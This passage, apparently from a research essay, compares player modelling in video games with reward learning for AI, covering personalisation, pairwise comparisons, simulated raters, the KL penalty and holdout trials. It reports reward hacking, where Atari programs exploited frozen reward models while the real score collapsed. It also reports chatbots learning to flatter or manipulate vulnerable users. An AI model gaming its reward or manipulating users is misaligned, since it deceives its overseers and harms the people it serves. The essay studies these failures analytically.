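Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They learned the qualities from many people's comparisons, so about ten answers from a new user were enough to estimate the weights. In a test, real users preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. This is good evidence that a short series of comparisons can reveal something about what a person will choose next, but not that the chosen responses served people better.

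Ten answers can also produce a wrong profile. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are experts, who choose a brief answer over a detailed one 80% of the time, and half are beginners, who do so 20% of the time. Someone who picks the detailed answer twice has a 94% chance of being a beginner. But 4% of experts will also make those two choices, perhaps because they were asking about an unfamiliar subject. With a million users, the system would mistake 20,000 experts for beginners. If it then gives them only detailed answers, they can't correct the profile by choosing brief ones. A game that removes coins after a player misses one has the same fault. Even a correct profile can go out of date, as the Hexad scores may have done.

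Personalisation can also remove a protection that averaging provides. If most users prefer honesty to flattery, a single reward model scores the honest reply higher, so everybody gets it. Personalised reward models would favour flattery for the minority who prefer it. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to treat vulnerable users differently without any explicit profile, and a personalised reward model would make this easier by estimating what each user responds to. Adapting the length of an answer carries little of this risk. Adapting how much the model agrees with the user carries more, because the users who reward agreement most may be the ones who particularly need someone to disagree with them.

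## Which remedies reached reward learning, and did they come from games?

Game researchers tried some of these remedies before AI developers did. Pedersen and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of Mario levels in 2009, eight years before Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of Atari clips. The dates alone don't show that reward learning took the idea from games, because people who face the same problem often find the same solution. Showing that it did would take a citation, a shared author or some other acknowledgement. Without one, it is safer to treat similar methods as independent inventions, or as drawn from older work that both fields knew.

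Even this standard can mislead, because researchers cite papers that had little effect on them and pick up ideas in conversation that never appear in a reference list.

### Where the comparisons came from

Pedersen et al. and Christiano et al. both let people prefer either option or call the two equal, but they offered different fourth answers. Pedersen's players could say that neither level was fun, while Christiano's raters could say that they couldn't compare the two clips, which gives no information about how good either clip is.

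Pedersen and colleagues fitted their models by evolution, while Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry rule. For the Atari clips, Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pushes the two scores closer together.

Christiano and colleagues cite no studies of player modelling. They credit the rule to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952, and relate it to work on choice by the psychologists Luce and Shepard. The closest work they cite is *Breeding a diversity of Super Mario behaviors* (2016), by Sørensen, Olsen and Risi, in which people repeatedly pick the Mario behaviours they like and a program breeds new ones from them. Christiano and colleagues mention it once, alongside studies of evolving pictures and designing animations, as an example of using human preferences outside reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues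 don't say that they took anything from it.

They are much more specific about what they took from robotics and machine learning. They say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two earlier papers, one of them *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli.

The same three researchers, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, had published an earlier version of the approach in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). They wanted to train swarms of small robots. It is hard to write a reward function for one robot in a swarm, or to demonstrate what it should do, but an expert can still say which of two behaviours looks better. In their method, the robot demonstrates a behaviour, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot uses the rankings to choose what to try next. Akrour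 and colleagues name energy-based learning and learning to rank, which search engines use to order results, as their two inspirations. Only one of their 29 references is about a game, and it concerns a method for optimising a Tetris-playing program.

*Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, another paper at the same 2011 conference, described itself as a first step towards combining reinforcement learning with preference learning, the branch of machine learning that predicts which options people or other judges prefer. Pedersen and colleagues had already used the term "preference learning" for their Mario models, and the name of their answer format, forced choice, comes from experimental psychology. Player modelling and reward learning share roots in psychology, statistics and machine learning, which explains their resemblance even if neither borrowed from the other.

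*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) cites no player-modelling studies either. The games it discusses are chess, Othello and Atari, and the aim in each is to make a program play in a particular way, usually well. In the chess work, Wirth and Fürnkranz turned experts' notes on published games, such as "!" for a very good move, into preferences between moves and positions. With 2.12 million of these preferences, their program approached the performance of a carefully hand-built formula for judging positions.

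Wirth and Fürnkranz published the later version of this work in a journal on AI in games that also published player-modelling research, so the two groups could have read and borrowed from each other's work. But the citations suggest that the remedies came from robotics, statistics and psychology.

### Video games as a test bed

Games did give reward learning a place to test its methods. A video game keeps score, so researchers can hide the score from a program, train it on human judgements, and then use the score to check what it learned. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) covered the score with a black background and also withheld the signals that a life or a game had ended, because a program could learn from those that it had done badly.

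Christiano and colleagues tested their method on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. They also ran versions in which a simulated rater always preferred the clip that had earned more points. The table compares the results with those of ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the real score.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| Pong, BeamRider | Matched or came close with 3,300 simulated comparisons |
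| Seaquest, Q*bert | Came close with simulated comparisons, but learned more slowly; with human ones, never beat the first level of Q*bert |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot with simulated comparisons, but never caught up |
| Enduro | Did better with human comparisons than with the real score |

Enduro is a racing game that rewards overtaking, which a program driving at random rarely does. The raters preferred any progress towards passing another car, so the program could start learning before it first overtook. In Q*bert, the short clips may have been too confusing for them to judge.

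Agents trained on human comparisons often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated ones, but human comparisons were still cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

The experiments also showed that training a program on a reward model that nobody updates can go wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, their Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model, trained only on early, clumsy play, had evidently learned to penalise missing the ball but not to reward winning the point.

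Ibarz and colleagues studied this failure more closely in nine games. They added recordings of an expert player to as many as 6,800 comparisons, most of them from a simulated rater. Their programs beat simple imitation of the expert in seven games and exceeded human performance in two, Pong and Enduro. The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new programs on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed, because the new programs had found loopholes in the reward models. The researchers saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. When raters kept judging new clips, they could mark a loophole as bad soon after the program started using it.

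This is good evidence for collecting fresh feedback, at least where raters can see what has gone wrong. Raters can spot an endless rally, but they often can't tell that a persuasive answer is wrong.

Human raters caused other problems that the simulated one didn't. They preferred clips in which the program seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards left programs stuck repeating behaviour that made no progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters also marked the program down for dying, which doesn't lower the score in that game. Ibarz and colleagues count this as misalignment with the real reward. But a person might reasonably want a character to stay alive whatever the score, so the score is the right standard for judging the learned reward only if the aim is to score points.

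Learning from demonstrations alone was harder. When Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) wrote *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, programs given the score outperformed humans on 70% of Atari games, but no IRL method had reached human level on any. One reason is that an Atari game's input has 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid robot. Another is that experts can do opposite things for the same reason. If half the demonstrations dodge an obstacle to the left and half to the right, a crude method may learn to reward both moves about equally and produce a driver that wavers between them and crashes.

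Tucker and colleagues gave their method eight recordings of expert play by another program. The method came close to the expert on Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks. On Enduro, it learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, and it scored far below the expert's 400 points.

Since these experiments, developers have used learning from comparisons to train language models, where there is often no score to check the result against. Systems such as SIMA 2 and NitroGen, which use one set of trained weights across several commercial games, have partly replaced programs trained separately for each game. Games are still a test bed, but for much more general systems. Luo and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 play unfamiliar games without instructions and have to work out the goal themselves.

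### Recording what people could have chosen

Lu and colleagues' records of play noted when a bot left a reward that was within reach. In reward learning, the same concern is part of a general theory, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan called reward-rational choice. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where each option stands for some behaviour by the robot:

P(feedback) ∝ exp(β × average reward of the behaviour it stands for)

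For example, suppose a person can press a button to stop a robot. Pressing it stands for "stay still", worth 0, and doing nothing stands for "carry on". With β = 1, someone who values the robot's work at 2 will let it carry on 88% of the time, and someone who values it at −2 will do so 12% of the time. Doing nothing is therefore about seven times as likely from the first person as from the second. But if the person has left the room, doing nothing is the only option in the choice set, so it gives no evidence about what they value.

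Developers using RLHF know which options a rater chose between with almost no extra work, because they show the rater both answers. With feedback from ordinary users, they may not know which options the user noticed. A chatbot user who doesn't press thumbs-down may be satisfied or may never have noticed the button. The evidence that recording options helps is still modest. It is mostly theory and simulations, and in Lu and colleagues' own test, recording declined options improved some estimates but worsened another.

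Reward-rational choice dates from 2020, so it can't have come from Lu and colleagues' 2026 study. Runarsson and Lucas's 2012 work on Othello is a closer precedent. It assumed that the moves players chose were better than the alternatives, an approach Wirth and colleagues note is close to IRL. But Runarsson and Lucas were trying to build a good Othello program, not to find out what its opponents enjoyed.

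### Simulated people

Reward-learning researchers have used simulated people since at least 2011. In Akrour and colleagues' maze experiment, a simulated expert always preferred the robot that got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. Their robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's rankings directly. Averaging over 41 runs, as they did, would have required thousands of rankings from a real expert. Game researchers use bots with known preferences for the same purpose, but Ibarz and colleagues based their simulated raters on the Atari score, with no sign of borrowing from player modelling.

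A simulated rater also makes faults easier to locate. If a program trained on its answers plays badly, either the reward model doesn't fit the answers or the program doesn't maximise the reward. With a human rater, the cause could also be careless answers or a person who wants something other than points. Researchers now use more elaborate stand-ins, such as the large reward model in Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimisation and the language models that Williams and colleagues used to simulate vulnerable users. These are good for finding ways that training can fail, but less reliable for predicting how well it will work with people. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, human raters gave worse results than the simulated rater.

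### Holdout groups

Games and reward learning both took the randomised experiment from elsewhere rather than from each other. Chai and Meta both kept comparison groups in their chatbot trials, as the puzzle-game company did. Such a trial can still mislead if it doesn't measure the harm, as happened with OpenAI's user test of its sycophantic update.

Personalisation also has to be the only thing the holdout group lacks. Luo and colleagues describe a trial of a match-three puzzle game in which GPT-4 chose the level settings for some players and the others got random settings. The 102 players completed 55% of the levels they started with GPT-4's settings and 35% of those with random settings. But completion rates already differed on the first level, before GPT-4 had any information about how the person played, so it may simply have made easier levels. A better holdout group would have played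 levels that GPT-4 had designed for other people.

### Limits on how far a system may adapt

Hamlet charged itself a cost for each intervention, partly to keep players from noticing its help. RLHF developers commonly charge a language model for moving away from its starting point:

score to maximise = reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

The optimal policy under this rule is the starting model with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ) and then rescaled. Suppose the starting model flatters 10% of the time and answers honestly the other 90%, and a faulty reward model scores flattery one point higher. Without a penalty, training would push flattery towards 100%. With λ = 0.2 it reaches 94%, and with λ = 1 only 23%. The penalty therefore reduces the benefit of a correct reward as much as the damage from a faulty one.

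The penalty is used because a reward model is most reliable on replies like those it was trained on. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early and didn't give a better result for the same amount of change from the starting model. It also preserves the starting model's faults, so a model that already flatters people will tend to keep doing so.

The penalty is also weak because it is averaged over conversations. If a chatbot changes its behaviour towards only 2% of users, the penalty is about a fiftieth of what it would be for the same change towards everyone. This makes it a poor defence against the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found. Carroll and colleagues' proposal to penalise shifts in users' tastes targets the harm more directly.

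Hamlet's cost and the RLHF penalty look similar, but they address different problems, and there is no documented link between them. The Mario and racetrack generators could have used something like the RLHF penalty, since both searched freely among levels unlike those in their data. Penalizing unfamiliar levels would have made their predictions more believable but the levels less varied.

### Letting users decide

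Players can often set a game's difficulty themselves, and ChatGPT users can now adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. People can also tell a chatbot what they want in words, which is far more flexible than a menu. Settings menus are so common in software that either field could have adopted them independently, so a link to games would be hard to establish.

The evidence on flexible control is mixed. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, 130 players of a game about a campus festival either typed freely to characters run by a language model or chose from preset lines with scripted replies. Those who typed felt more autonomous but found the game more mentally demanding and less usable, and trusted it less. Overall enjoyment didn't differ significantly. Because the two groups also got different kinds of reply, the result doesn't isolate the effect of control. In a virtual-reality puzzle study with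 24 people, letting an AI system play on its own left players with the least work but reduced their enjoyment and sense of autonomy. That makes sense for a puzzle, which people play because they want to solve it, but someone booking a flight may be happy to do less.

### What games now take from AI

Methods are now moving from AI research into games. Barthet and colleagues' Affectively framework offers predicted emotion as a training signal through Gym, the OpenAI toolkit that Christiano and colleagues used for their Atari experiments. Luo and colleagues warn that a program trained this way can exploit errors in the emotion model, a problem already familiar from AI research.

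Language models also let researchers simulate players in more detail. Beyond Playtesting trains them on records of real players in a large online game, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, to predict how people would react to a change before a studio makes it. MeepleLM uses 1,727 rulebooks and 150,000 reviews to predict how different groups of players would review a board game. Such predictions would be useful because trying a bad change on real players is expensive. But a simulation trained on past behaviour may fail on the changes a studio most wants to test, because they are unlike anything in the records.

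A more capable model doesn't necessarily predict players' responses better. Collins and colleagues compared models' judgements of 121 new strategy games with those of more than 450 people, and found that better reasoning about optimal play didn't reliably bring a model's judgements closer to people's. Another study tested how well three models that process images and text could predict engagement from footage of nine shooter games. Without examples to learn from, they often did no better than always guessing the more common answer for that game. Language models did better at judging difficulty. In Wordle, words that took people more guesses also tended to take the models more, although how closely the two matched depended on the model and the prompt. So far, these models, like earlier methods, seem to estimate difficulty more easily than enjoyment.

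The table sets out the main failures and remedies. "Descended" means that there is a documented link from games to reward learning.

| Failure | Remedy in games | Counterpart in reward learning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use rating scales differently | Comparing pairs of levels | Comparing pairs of clips or replies | Parallel, with shared roots |
| Lack of opportunity looks like dislike | Recording declined options | Reward-rational choice; showing raters both replies | Parallel |
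| Nobody knows a real person's true reward | Bots with known tastes | Simulated raters | Parallel |
| A learned reward has no answer key | The game's own score | Atari scores, hidden during training | Descended, from games but not from player modelling |
| Records confuse cause and correlation | Random holdout groups | Randomised trials of chatbots | Parallel, with shared roots |
| Adaptation goes too far | A cost for each intervention | A penalty for leaving the starting model | Parallel |
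| A search exploits the model's errors | New player feedback, which Barthet and colleagues proposed for their racetracks | New comparisons throughout training | Parallel, but not adopted in the racetrack study |
| The system guesses wrongly what someone wants | Difficulty settings | Personality settings and written instructions | Parallel |
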